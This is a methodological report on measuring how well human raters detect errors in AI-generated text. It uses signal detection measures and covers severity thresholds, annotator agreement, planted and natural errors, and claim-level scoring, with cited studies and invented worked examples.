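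Claims that are too large cause a different problem. AI checkers tend to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). Splitting the claim helps only if the checker has suitable evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised accuracy on one data set by 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that data set and lowered accuracy by 0.07 on another.

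A claim can also change its meaning when an annotator takes it out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a report that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. An annotator might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations", find that he opposes the regulation of AI, and mark the claim false. The record would then include an error that isn't in the output, and a rater who rightly approved the output would seem to have missed it. They say a claim needs the missing context if restoring it would change the verdict.

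Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies benefited in both ways, or that each benefited in only one. Metropolitansky and Larson's software extracts no claims from a sentence like this unless readers would probably agree on its meaning. Annotators recording errors can mark such a claim as unsettled.

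### Order, grouping and omissions

A history of the bicycle could describe each invention accurately but put them in the wrong order. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues argue in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) that a list of independent true-or-false checks cannot represent such mistakes. Such a list also works poorly for open-ended questions. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers may name different dishes and be equally good.

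The GAMUT benchmark begins with a structured description of a good answer. Some lists in the description require every item, others require only a sufficient number, and processes have steps in a fixed order. Fixed rules then turn the description into yes-or-no checks, which might cover whether the answer names at least two of seven suitable dishes or gives the steps in the right order. Annotators can record structural errors in the same way, with an entry that covers several claims instead of one.

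GAMUT also separates answers that leave out a required fact from answers that contradict it. FActScore cannot make this distinction because a missing claim cannot be marked false. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a language model remove the most important piece of information from answers to 6,733 questions. On open-ended questions, the average FActScore hardly changed, from 83.62 to 83.58 per cent. When the model falsified the information instead, the score fell to 78.84 per cent, a small drop for an error in the most important part of the answer.

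Wanner and colleagues also had a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it was true. Human annotators should do the same before they check any facts, because finding an error may make a claim seem more important. The label is harder to apply to broad questions. In an average answer, the model called about 11 of 29 claims vital when the question was open-ended, but only about 4 of 22 when it had a single correct answer.

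### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Researchers can count only the original mistake or also every error that follows from it, as with the arithmetic slip in the ten-step solution. *SIRCA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in AI agents, labels the two separately. If an agent assumes that a setting is 40 without looking it up and later uses 40 in a calculation, the assumption is the origin of the error and the calculation is its propagation.

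The error rate depends on whether an error that follows from an earlier one is counted separately. In the Orwell answer, the interval in claim 7 is wrong because the date in claim 5 is wrong. If both count as errors, three of the seven claims are false (43 per cent). If the two count as one error, the rate is two in seven (29 per cent) when claim 7 stays in the list as acceptable, or two in six (33 per cent) when it is removed.

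Counting every false claim measures how much false information a reader receives, since a reader who copies a claim that follows from an earlier mistake still repeats a falsehood. Counting each mistake once is better for measuring a rater's ability. If two claims are false because of the same wrong publication date, a rater will probably catch both or miss both, depending on whether they know the correct date, so the second error adds little information about the rater. If the record links the two claims, researchers can calculate both figures.

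*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it only restates an earlier error, but as incorrect if it uses the error to advance the argument. If a model falsely reports a dog's bark and then chooses an answer because of it, both steps are incorrect. The test records the second as the same kind of error as the first, a claim about a sound that is not there, because the reasoning may be valid.

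*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first incorrect step, but this also discards later errors unrelated to the first, such as the one in step 7 of Yeadon and colleagues' example.

### How far annotators agree

Even experts often disagree about whether a claim is true. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, agreement between experts was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two graduate students who labelled 200 claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) agreed on 73 per cent of them. The two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study agreed on 78 per cent, and the annotators who labelled 500 claims from research papers for *FactReview* (2026) agreed on 82.6 per cent.

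Niwa and colleagues report a much higher figure. When two new annotators relabelled 50 claims, both matched the original label on 94 per cent. But they were given the passage that each original label was based on, so they did not have to search for evidence or choose between sources. Their agreement shows that people interpret the same passage in the same way, which is easier than reaching the same answer after finding the evidence independently.

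Practice can help annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators, who had to decide which sentences contained factual claims, discussed their disagreements after each of two practice rounds. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.72 in the final labelling, on the same kind of scale as the *NewsBench* figure.

There is less evidence about severity. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers. The checker labelled 76 of the 263 substantive, meaning they might affect the results or mislead a typical reader. The reviewers labelled 86 substantive, and 62 mistakes were on both lists.

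The checker and the reviewers therefore agreed on 225 of the 263 mistakes (86 per cent), including 62 that both called substantive and 163 that neither did. Because most of the mistakes were minor, chance alone would produce agreement on about 57 per cent. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is (0.86 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about 0.66 using unrounded figures. This is fairly good, but if only substantive mistakes count, whether 38 of the mistakes count depends on the annotator.

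That figure may not apply to other studies. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, and they chose papers in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake. The figure also compares people with a machine, using two levels of severity. Two people separating minor, major and critical errors may agree less often. Researchers can score the raters once with each annotator's severity labels to see whether the disagreements affect d′ or c.

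### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can plant an error by altering a correct output. They then know where the error is and what it replaced, and can show the original to some raters and the altered version to others. Natural errors, which the model made by itself, are the kind raters would meet in practice, but the record of them may be incomplete.

Planted errors can be unrealistic. In one of Wanner and colleagues' falsified answers, the model changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux but left the words "Chiricahua Apache" later in the same sentence. A reader who knew nothing about Geronimo could notice the contradiction. Someone planting an error should change every passage that depends on the original fact, or record the contradiction as a second error.

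Text without planted errors may still contain natural ones, so unaltered outputs need an error record too. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of 2,500 published papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. Not all of these reports were correct, but if a study planted errors in some published papers and labelled the rest error-free, most of those labels would probably be wrong.

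Researchers cannot rely on an AI checker to complete the record of errors. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found an average of 60 per cent of them. It did better on mathematics (67 per cent) than on wrong cross-references (54 per cent), so a record it made alone would be more complete for some kinds of error than for others.

*FactReview* has a full inventory of claims for 60 papers (7,300 claims, about 122 per paper) and only selected claims for another 240 (about 9 per paper). It uses all 300 papers to test whether a system judges claims correctly, but only the 60 with full inventories to test whether the system finds every claim. Similarly, researchers can use a partial error record to check whether raters caught the listed errors, but not to conclude that an objection to another passage was a false alarm.

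If annotators miss an error that a rater catches, the catch is counted as a false alarm. Suppose a rater sees 100 outputs with errors and 100 without, and rejects 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Then H = 0.80, F = 0.10, d′ = 2.12 and c = +0.22. Now suppose the annotators overlooked the errors in 20 of the incorrect outputs, 16 of which the rater rejected. The recorded totals are then 80 incorrect outputs with 64 rejections, so H is still 0.80, and 120 correct outputs with 26 rejections, so F rises to 0.22. Sensitivity (d′) falls to 1.63 and bias (c) to −0.03. The annotators' mistakes make the rater seem less able to detect errors and no longer inclined to approve.

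Researchers can estimate how many errors the annotators overlook by planting some in the outputs before annotation begins. If the annotators record 18 of 20 planted errors, they may be finding about 90 per cent of the natural ones, or fewer if the planted errors are easier to notice.

### Faults in the reference labels

Labels can also be wrong because a scoring program misreads the answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied whether a wrong hint makes AI systems less accurate. In a test with a small model, separate from their main experiments, the scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, so the hint seemed to have lowered accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

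In fact, all 800 answers were right. The prompt had asked for a citation marker after the answer, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The model's use of the marker varied with the hint, so a difference in formatting looked like a difference in accuracy. In a study of raters, the same fault would have caused approvals of right answers to be counted as missed errors. Reading a sample of the answers the program marks wrong is a simple way to find such faults. Pagadala and colleagues also found that a program had rejected right numbers because they came with a unit or description, such as "115 students" instead of "115".

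The choice of source can have a large effect too. VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no support. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. Where both human annotators agreed on a label, VeriScore was correct for 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. An error record based on its rejections alone would list many errors that do not exist, and raters who approved those passages would seem to have missed them.

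Human labels can be wrong in the opposite direction, by accepting false claims. The AI judge in *NewsBench* called some claims false that the experts had accepted. After examining the experts' reasoning, the researchers concluded that about 85 per cent of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or at least defensible, so some of its apparent false alarms were reasonable objections.

Raters' objections can reveal errors that annotators overlooked, but researchers should not recheck only the rejected outputs, because that would inflate the raters' scores. Some false alarms could be reclassified as hits, but approved outputs with overlooked errors would still be counted as correct approvals rather than misses. Researchers can instead give annotators a mixture of rejected and approved outputs, without saying which is which, and correct the record for both.

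## Scoring whole responses against a threshold

The simplest scoring rules give each output a single label. An output counts as incorrect if its recorded errors are bad enough to cross a set threshold.

| Rule | An output is incorrect if | The remaining outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | the record lists at least one error | are correct |
| Major or worse | its worst error is major or critical | are correct |
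| Critical only | its worst error is critical | are correct |
| Minimum share | fewer than, say, 80 per cent of its claims are correct | are correct |
| Minor outputs left out | its worst error is major or critical | are correct if clean; minor ones drop out of the analysis |

The seven-claim Orwell answer, whose worst fault was the missing *Animal Farm*, is correct under the critical-only rule and incorrect under the other four.

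### Thresholds in published studies

Studies of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, have set the threshold in opposite ways. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, every response labelled as hallucinated has at least one passage marked as wrong, and many are plausible apart from a local error. *HalluScore* (2026) tells annotators to label an answer "no hallucination" if it is sound apart from an inaccurate passage, and to write down that passage. A biography of Orwell with one wrong date would therefore count as incorrect in the first collection and correct in the second. Because *HalluScore* records the inaccurate passage, other researchers can still apply the any-error rule to such answers.

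*HalluScore* also labels wrong answers "no hallucination" if the model expresses doubt. That makes sense for measuring unjustified confidence. But a study of raters that used these labels would count rejecting a hesitant wrong answer as a false alarm.

Under the any-error rule, whether a response is scored as incorrect also depends on which kinds of error count. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, counts misjudged certainty, risk or urgency as well as false statements. An answer with every fact right would therefore be incorrect if it made an emergency sound routine.

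The threshold can greatly change how many outputs count as incorrect. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81 per cent had a problem of some kind. A study of raters that used these answers could therefore count anywhere from 20 to 81 per cent of them as incorrect, depending on its threshold.

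A very high threshold may leave too few incorrect outputs to analyse. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 356 draft notes of doctor's visits. Reviewers had no quality concerns about 68 per cent of them and found hallucinations that could cause serious harm in nine. If those nine were the only incorrect outputs, each decision about them would change H by 11 percentage points. A rater who caught six would have an H of 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.93. Researchers who care mainly about critical errors will usually have to plant such errors or collect many more outputs.

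### The invented data under four rules

The raters in the invented data set rejected 16 of 160 clean outputs, 36 of 120 minor ones, 48 of 80 major ones and 36 of 40 critical ones. Changing the rule gives these results:

| Rule | Incorrect outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 120 of 240 | 16 of 160 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
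| Major or worse | 84 of 120 | 52 of 280 | 0.70 | 0.186 | 1.42 | +0.18 |
| Critical only | 36 of 40 | 100 of 360 | 0.90 | 0.278 | 1.87 | −0.35 |
| Minor outputs left out | 84 of 120 | 16 of 160 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The minimum-share rule has no row of its own because every output here has ten claims, and the number of wrong claims rises by one with each severity level. Requiring 100 per cent of claims to be correct is therefore the same as the any-error rule, 90 per cent the same as "major or worse", and 80 per cent the same as "critical only". The rules can give different results on real outputs. A thirty-claim answer with one critical error is 97 per cent correct, so it would pass a 90 per cent minimum but fail the "critical only" rule.

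The same 400 decisions make these raters look lenient under the any-error rule and strict under the critical-only rule. Under the any-error rule, they approve half of the incorrect outputs, so a supervisor might tell them to be more suspicious. Under the critical-only rule, they catch nine in ten incorrect outputs but also reject more than a quarter of the correct ones, so a supervisor who saw only that row might tell them to be less strict.

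The raters' criterion stays at the same level of apparent wrongness, but the two bell curves move when the threshold rises from "any error" to "critical only". The least suspicious outputs in the incorrect group move to the correct group, where they are the most suspicious. Both groups now seem worse on average, so the neutral point between them moves towards the "wrong" end and passes the criterion. Because c measures bias from the neutral point, it changes sign.

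The ideal value of c moves the other way. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the ideal c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect outputs, divided by d′. The any-error rule gives 160 correct outputs and 240 incorrect ones, so the ideal is ln(160/240) ÷ 1.28, or −0.32. It is negative because most outputs are incorrect, so a rater should lean towards rejecting. The critical-only rule gives 360 correct outputs and 40 incorrect ones, so the ideal is +1.17. The raters' actual values are +0.64 and −0.35, so by this standard they are much too lenient under the first rule and much too strict under the second. However, the two kinds of mistake are unlikely to be equally harmful when the errors are critical. If approving an output with a critical error does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the ideal c under the critical-only rule is 0, and the raters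 are only slightly too strict.

### What happens when the threshold moves

The fall in c from row to row is not peculiar to these numbers. Suppose a rule labels N₁ outputs incorrect and N₀ correct. The mildest incorrect group contains n outputs, and raters reject a share r of them. Moving that group into the correct category gives

new H = H + n(H − r) ÷ (N₁ − n)

new F = F + n(r − F) ÷ (N₀ + n)

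When the threshold changes from "any error" to "major or worse", n = 120 and r = 0.30. The new H is 0.50 + 120 × 0.20 ÷ 120 = 0.70, and the new F is 0.10 + 120 × 0.20 ÷ 280 = 0.186, as in the table.

If raters reject worse outputs more often, r is below H, because H is an average over this group and worse groups. Removing this group from the incorrect outputs therefore raises H. Likewise, r is above F, because F is an average over better outputs, so adding the group to the correct outputs raises F. Since z increases with the proportion, z(H) and z(F) both rise, and c, which is minus half their sum, falls.

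Sensitivity rises if z(H) rises more than z(F), and falls if z(F) rises more. In the invented data, d′ rises from 1.28 to 1.42. But if the raters had rejected 54 of the 120 minor outputs instead of 36, with everything else unchanged, the any-error rule would give H = 0.575, F = 0.10 and d′ = 1.47, while "major or worse" would give H = 0.70, F = 0.25 and d′ = 1.20. Sensitivity would fall because these raters treat minor errors more like major ones than like no error, and the second rule counts their rejections of minor outputs as false alarms. Bias would still fall, from +0.55 to +0.08.

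The result requires only that r lie between F and H. It can fail when trivial errors are conspicuous and serious ones are well hidden, as in the pair of programs from Wen and colleagues in which the worse program was harder to fault. Suppose raters see 100 clean outputs, 100 with a misspelt name and 100 with a subtle but serious error, and reject 10, 70 and 40 of them respectively. The any-error rule gives H = 0.55, F = 0.10 and a d′ of 1.41. If only the serious errors count, H and F are both 0.40 and d′ is 0. These raters notice many errors, but they reject seriously wrong outputs at the same rate as the rest. When r is above H, raising the threshold always lowers d′, and c can move in either direction. Researchers should therefore check the rejection rate for each severity level before they interpret a change in c.

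Both rates rose together in a radiology study, *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009). Four experienced radiologists independently marked the nodules they saw in 25 chest scans. The researchers then scored each radiologist against lists compiled from the other three.

| A nodule is on the list if | Average nodules on the list | Average hit rate | Average false alarms per scan |
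|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three marked it | 82.8 | 51.0% | 0.33 |
| at least two marked it | 46.5 | 67.4% | 0.79 |
| all three marked it | 20.0 | 83.2% | 1.39 |

The radiologists' marks were the same in every row. The threshold here is agreement between experts rather than severity, but the arithmetic is similar, because a nodule that only one of three experts marked is probably hard for the fourth to see too. We can't calculate d′ from these figures, because false alarms are counted per scan and nobody can say how many places in a scan could have had one. Medical papers, including this one, call the hit rate "sensitivity", so a reader could easily take the last row as evidence that the radiologists were better at seeing nodules.

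### Leaving out borderline outputs

Researchers can avoid deciding whether minor errors count by dropping the outputs that have them. Whenever r lies between F and H, this makes the raters look better at telling outputs apart than either rule for keeping those outputs does. It combines the higher H of the "major or worse" rule (0.70) with the lower F of the any-error rule (0.10). The resulting d′ is 1.81, compared with 1.42 under the "major or worse" rule and 1.28 under the any-error rule, and c is between the values for the two rules. Dropping the major outputs too would leave only the clean and critical ones, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10. This would raise d′ to 2.56, twice its value under the any-error rule, and bring c to 0, but it would discard half of the outputs.

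Medical researchers know this as part of the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that many diseases lie on a continuum which doctors divide at a threshold, and that tests most often misclassify people close to that threshold. They imagine trying out a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic. The women there are mostly either definitely pregnant or very likely not pregnant, so the test seems more accurate than it would in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

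They also give simulated figures for a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study of the test compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a hit rate of 97 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which give a d′ of 3.76. Another study uses the general population and finds rates of 72 and 8 per cent, which give a d′ of 1.99. A study of raters that used only flawless and terrible outputs could overstate their ability in the same way, even if it never formally excluded any outputs.

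Leaving outputs out is easier to defend when nobody knows the right label. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* counted a software detection as neither right nor wrong when the reference standard listed the finding as indeterminate. An output whose only suspected error remains unsettled should be treated similarly. Leaving out outputs with minor errors is harder to defend, because the annotators know the error is there and only have to decide whether it matters. A study that leaves these out measures how well raters separate clean outputs from clearly bad ones. That may be worth knowing, but it is an easier task than most raters face.

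Researchers should choose the exclusions before they see the ratings, because otherwise they may find reasons to drop the outputs that raters got wrong. They should also report how many outputs they left out and how many of those the raters rejected. If they report that they left out 120 outputs and raters rejected 36 of them, anyone can count the outputs with minor errors as above or below the threshold and recalculate d′ and c.

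### Ratings of slightly and badly false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for *Fakes of Varying Shades* that can be used to test these results on real people. They used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, one genuine, one with subtle ("minor") fabrications and one with blatant ("major") ones. For Napoleon's height, the genuine answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor version 5 feet 4 and the major version 7 feet 2.

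Each of the 419 participants saw six answers of each type, to 18 different questions. They could like, dislike or share each answer, or do nothing, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

On average, participants liked 71.1 per cent of the genuine answers, 52.1 per cent of the slightly false ones and 34.2 per cent of the badly false ones. Nahar and colleagues analysed these rates without calculating d′ or c, but the rates can be recalculated as H and F. If a like counts as approval and anything else as rejection, the rejection rates are 0.289, 0.479 and 0.658. The three types were equally common, so under the any-error rule H is the average of the last two rates, 0.569, and F is 0.289. If only the badly false answers count as incorrect, H is 0.658 and F is the average of the first two, 0.384.

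But participants may withhold a like without rejecting the answer. They gave neither a like nor a dislike to 18 to 20 per cent of each type of answer, perhaps because they were unsure or not interested. The table therefore includes two other definitions of rejection, pressing "dislike" and giving an accuracy rating of 1 or 2. Participants disliked 10.4, 27.8 and 47.9 per cent of the three types, and gave an accuracy rating of 1 or 2 to about 8, 29 and 53 per cent.

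| What counts as rejection | Any error | Major only | Minor left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No like | d′ 0.73, c +0.19 | d′ 0.70, c −0.06 | d′ 0.96, c +0.07 |
| A dislike | d′ 0.95, c +0.78 | d′ 0.82, c +0.46 | d′ 1.21, c +0.66 |
| A rating of 1 or 2 | d′ 1.15, c +0.81 | d′ 0.97, c +0.41 | d′ 1.46, c +0.66 |

With all three definitions, c falls when slightly false answers are moved into the correct category. In the first row, this change turns a slight lean towards approval into a slight lean towards rejection. Sensitivity (d′) is highest when slightly false answers are excluded. Unlike in the invented data, it falls as the threshold rises, because participants rejected slightly false answers at a rate roughly midway between their rates for the other two kinds of answer.

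The definition of rejection affects c even more than the scoring rule does. Under the any-error rule, c is +0.19 if pressing nothing counts as rejection and +0.78 if it counts as approval. If participants had been forced to choose, c would probably have been between these two values. The values are also rough because they pool all participants.

Nahar and colleagues also use "minor" and "major" differently. Their labels describe how far the text departs from the truth, whereas the severity levels in this report depend on how the error affects the answer. If the question is how tall Napoleon was, 5 feet 4 is a wrong answer and would count as at least a major error. Rejecting it is therefore reasonable, and the "major only" column treats many sensible objections as false alarms.

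The scoring rule also changes the apparent effect of warnings. Nahar and colleagues found that the warning made participants rate false answers as less accurate without significantly changing their ratings of genuine ones. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection and any error makes an answer incorrect, the warning raises d′ from 1.03 to 1.27 and lowers c only from +0.85 to +0.77, which suggests that it made people better at telling true answers from false ones. If only badly false answers count as incorrect, d′ rises half as much, from 0.92 to 1.03, and c falls twice as far, from +0.50 to +0.33, which suggests that the warning mainly made people more willing to reject answers. The results differ because participants who saw the warning rejected more of the slightly false answers, and those extra rejections are hits under the first rule but false alarms under the second. Changing the rule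 can similarly reverse a comparison between two models.

### Thresholds based on the share of correct claims

A minimum-share rule does not need severity labels, so it is attractive when annotators disagree about which errors are serious. But it treats all claims as equally important. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the number of planets in the solar system. One long answer says there are nine. Another correctly says eight but swaps Earth and Venus when listing them in order. Both have a similar share of correct claims, although only the second answers the question correctly.

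In their experiment, a language model falsified the most important fact in each answer. For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore, or share of supported claims, fell only from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent. An answer that loses six percentage points changes from correct to incorrect only if it started less than six points above the threshold. With a minimum of 70 per cent, for example, an answer that fell from 83 to 77 would still be labelled correct. A minimum of 80 per cent would catch that answer, but it would also label many unaltered answers incorrect because of errors in minor details.

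Wanner and colleagues propose an alternative set of measures, VITAL, which uses a language model's labels for the importance of each claim. One measure is the share of vital claims that are supported. When the key fact was falsified, this share fell from 72.8 to 48.7 per cent for single-answer questions, a much larger drop than in the FActScore. It fell only from 82.7 to 75.4 per cent for open-ended questions, where the model labelled far more claims as vital.

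Another VITAL measure is a whole-response rule, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support.

| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | Unaltered | Key fact falsified | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |
| Open-ended questions | 52.7% | 73.8% | 45.5% |

For single-answer questions, the rule flagged nearly nine in ten of the falsified answers, but also 45 per cent of the unaltered ones. The second figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because the unaltered answers were ordinary GPT-4o responses that nobody had verified, and some of the flags were probably correct. Others may be mistakes by the checker, also GPT-4o, which could judge claims only against the sources supplied with each question. For open-ended questions, the gap between the shares of falsified and unaltered answers flagged was much smaller, partly because an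 answer with more vital claims is more likely to contain a wrong one.

Unwarranted flags would badly distort raters' scores. Suppose the rule flags 90 of 200 answers, but only 30 of those are wrong, and all the unflagged answers are right. A rater rejects 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 17 of the 170 right ones, including 6 of the 60 that the rule flagged by mistake. The true rates are H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, which give a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. If the flags are used as labels, the rater has rejected only 30 of 90 "incorrect" answers, so H drops to 0.33 while F stays at 0.10, and d′ becomes 0.85 and c becomes +0.86. A careful rater would therefore look poor and lenient, so people should check the flagged answers before using the flags to score raters. They should also check some unflagged answers, since the rule missed about a tenth of the deliberately falsified ones.

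Like FActScore, the rule cannot detect a missing fact. It flagged slightly fewer answers with the key fact removed than unaltered ones. VITAL has a companion rule that flags an answer if it lacks any item from a list of vital information taken from source documents. For single-answer questions, this flagged 68.1 per cent of the answers with the key fact removed and 54.3 per cent of the unaltered ones, a modest difference given that the missing fact was what the question asked for. A shorter list, limited to what an adequate answer must contain, would probably distinguish the two groups better.

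## Scoring individual claims

A label for a whole output does not show which claims a rater doubted. A rater who rejects the ten-claim Orwell answer may have spotted the wrong publication date, or may have wrongly suspected that Orwell never served in Burma. Researchers can tell these apart only if they have raters judge each claim and score each judgment. The signal is then a wrong claim, so a hit is calling a wrong claim wrong, and a false alarm is calling a correct claim wrong.

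### Verdicts on every claim, or free marks

Radiologists have a similar problem, because a scan may show several tumours or none. Chakraborty's chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* compares four ways of recording what a radiologist sees, each of which has an equivalent for text. The "ROC" in the title stands for "receiver operating characteristic".

| Radiology method | What the radiologist does | Equivalent for text |
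|---|---|---|
| ROC | Rates the whole image | Approves or rejects the whole output |
| Region of interest | Rates every region that the researcher has outlined | Gives a verdict on every listed claim |
| Location ROC | Rates the image and marks its most suspicious place | Approves or rejects the output and points to its most doubtful claim |
| Free-response ROC (FROC) | Marks and rates any number of suspicious places | Marks any claims that seem wrong |

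Only the region-of-interest and free-response methods can yield a judgement on every claim, and the region-of-interest method takes more work. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the accuracy of ten statements about online shoppers. The screen highlighted one statement at a time and greyed out the others. In their second experiment, which had 90 participants and four wrong statements, a session took about 24 minutes on average, including a questionnaire, test questions and practice. At that pace, a single verdict on each of the 4,000 claims in the invented data set would take about 160 hours. The free-response method is quicker because raters respond only to the claims they doubt.

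Asking about every claim also makes raters think about details they might otherwise have read past, such as the date "1948". Verdicts on every claim therefore measure how well people judge claims that have been pointed out to them. Free marks also depend on whether raters notice the claim, which is closer to what most readers of AI answers have to do.

A claim without a mark is harder to interpret than a verdict of "right". The rater may have checked the claim, skimmed it, felt a doubt too weak to report, or noticed an error and thought it trivial. Scoring treats all of these as approval. Some suspicions also go unrecorded. Chakraborty's *Empirical plots from FROC data* points out that researchers can count the abnormalities a reader failed to mark, because they know where those are, but not the harmless places the reader suspected and decided not to mark.

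The number of marks raters make depends heavily on what they gain or lose by making them. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes an observer guessing where the sun is behind thick cloud. If the observer earns a dollar for a correct mark and loses a dollar for each wrong one, they will probably make no marks. Without the fine, they will cover the sky with marks. We should expect the same behaviour from raters in a study that pays them for each error they find and doesn't fine them for false marks.

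Researchers can combine the two methods by collecting free marks first and then asking for verdicts on a sample of claims. If a rater left the wrong date unmarked but calls it wrong when asked, the rater knew enough to catch the error but either did not look closely or did not think it worth marking. If the rater still calls it right, more careful reading would probably not have helped. This comparison works only if raters cannot change their marks once the questions begin.

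### The mistake of copying one decision to every claim

A study may have only one decision per output but still want results for claims. A tempting shortcut is to treat approval of the output as approval of all its claims, and rejection as rejection of them all. In the invented data set, the 136 rejected outputs contain these claims:

| Severity level | Rejected outputs | Wrong claims in them | Right claims in them |
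|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 0 | 160 |
| Minor | 36 | 36 | 324 |
| Major | 48 | 96 | 384 |
| Critical | 36 | 108 | 252 |
| All | 136 | 240 | 1,120 |

The data set has 400 wrong claims and 3,600 right ones, so copying the decisions gives H = 240/400 = 0.60 and F = 1,120/3,600 = 0.31. The resulting d′ is 0.75 and c is +0.12.

Most of those false alarms are not mistakes. Of the 1,120 right claims that the raters seem to have rejected, 960 were in outputs that also contained an error, so rejecting the output was reasonable under the any-error rule. Even a perfect rater, who rejected all 240 flawed outputs and approved all 160 clean ones, would appear to reject 2,000 of the 3,600 right claims, or 56 per cent, without doubting any of them.

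Copying also makes 400 decisions look like 4,000. Any confidence interval that treats them as 4,000 separate judgements will be much too narrow.

### Rates based on marks

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the same raters had also marked every claim they thought was wrong, and that they marked 140 of the 400 wrong claims and 72 of the 3,600 right ones. Then H = 0.35 and F = 0.02, so d′ = 1.67 and c = +1.22. Sensitivity is more than twice the figure from copied decisions because right claims that happened to be near wrong ones no longer count against the raters.

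The new c is nearly twice the +0.64 that the any-error rule gave for whole outputs. This does not show that the raters became more lenient when they judged claims, because wrong claims are much rarer than flawed outputs and a sensible rater needs stronger evidence before marking one. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the ideal c for claims is ln(3,600/400) ÷ 1.67, or +1.32, and these raters are very slightly too ready to mark claims. For whole outputs under the any-error rule, the ideal was −0.32, and the same raters were far too lenient. The two values of c also describe different acts, since a rater who approves an output has made a decision but may leave a claim unmarked without ever considering it.

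Claim-level d′ also depends on how the annotators split the text. Suppose a finer split adds 3,600 obvious truths, such as "Orwell existed", which nobody marks. The raters' marks stay the same, but F falls to 72/7,200, or 0.01, so d′ rises to 1.94 and c to +1.36. These figures are therefore comparable between studies only if both split claims in the same way, and even then they depend on how many of the right claims were easy.

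### Matching a mark to an error

Before counting hits, researchers must decide whether each mark refers to an error in the record. In radiology, the greatest distance allowed between a mark and an abnormality is called the acceptance radius. For round nodules 10 millimetres across, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests accepting any mark within 10 millimetres of the centre. But the chapter advises against a rigid rule and recommends asking a radiologist from outside the study about doubtful marks.

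The choice of acceptance radius is partly subjective. Researchers had little guidance on which radius to use, so Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of acceptance radius*, had 21 radiologists look for nodules in 80 chest X-rays and scored their marks at radii from under 5 pixels to over 200. A study that compares two groups should at least use the same radius for both, because a larger radius would favour the group it was applied to.

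People differ on where an error in a text begins and ends. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compared the passages that an AI detector marked as false with those that human annotators had marked. The detector's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human ones, or 75 per cent. When the detector marked too much, its passage was on average 23 words longer than the human one, and when it marked too little, 31 words shorter. A rule requiring identical boundaries would have counted many of these as misses, although the detector had probably found the right problem.

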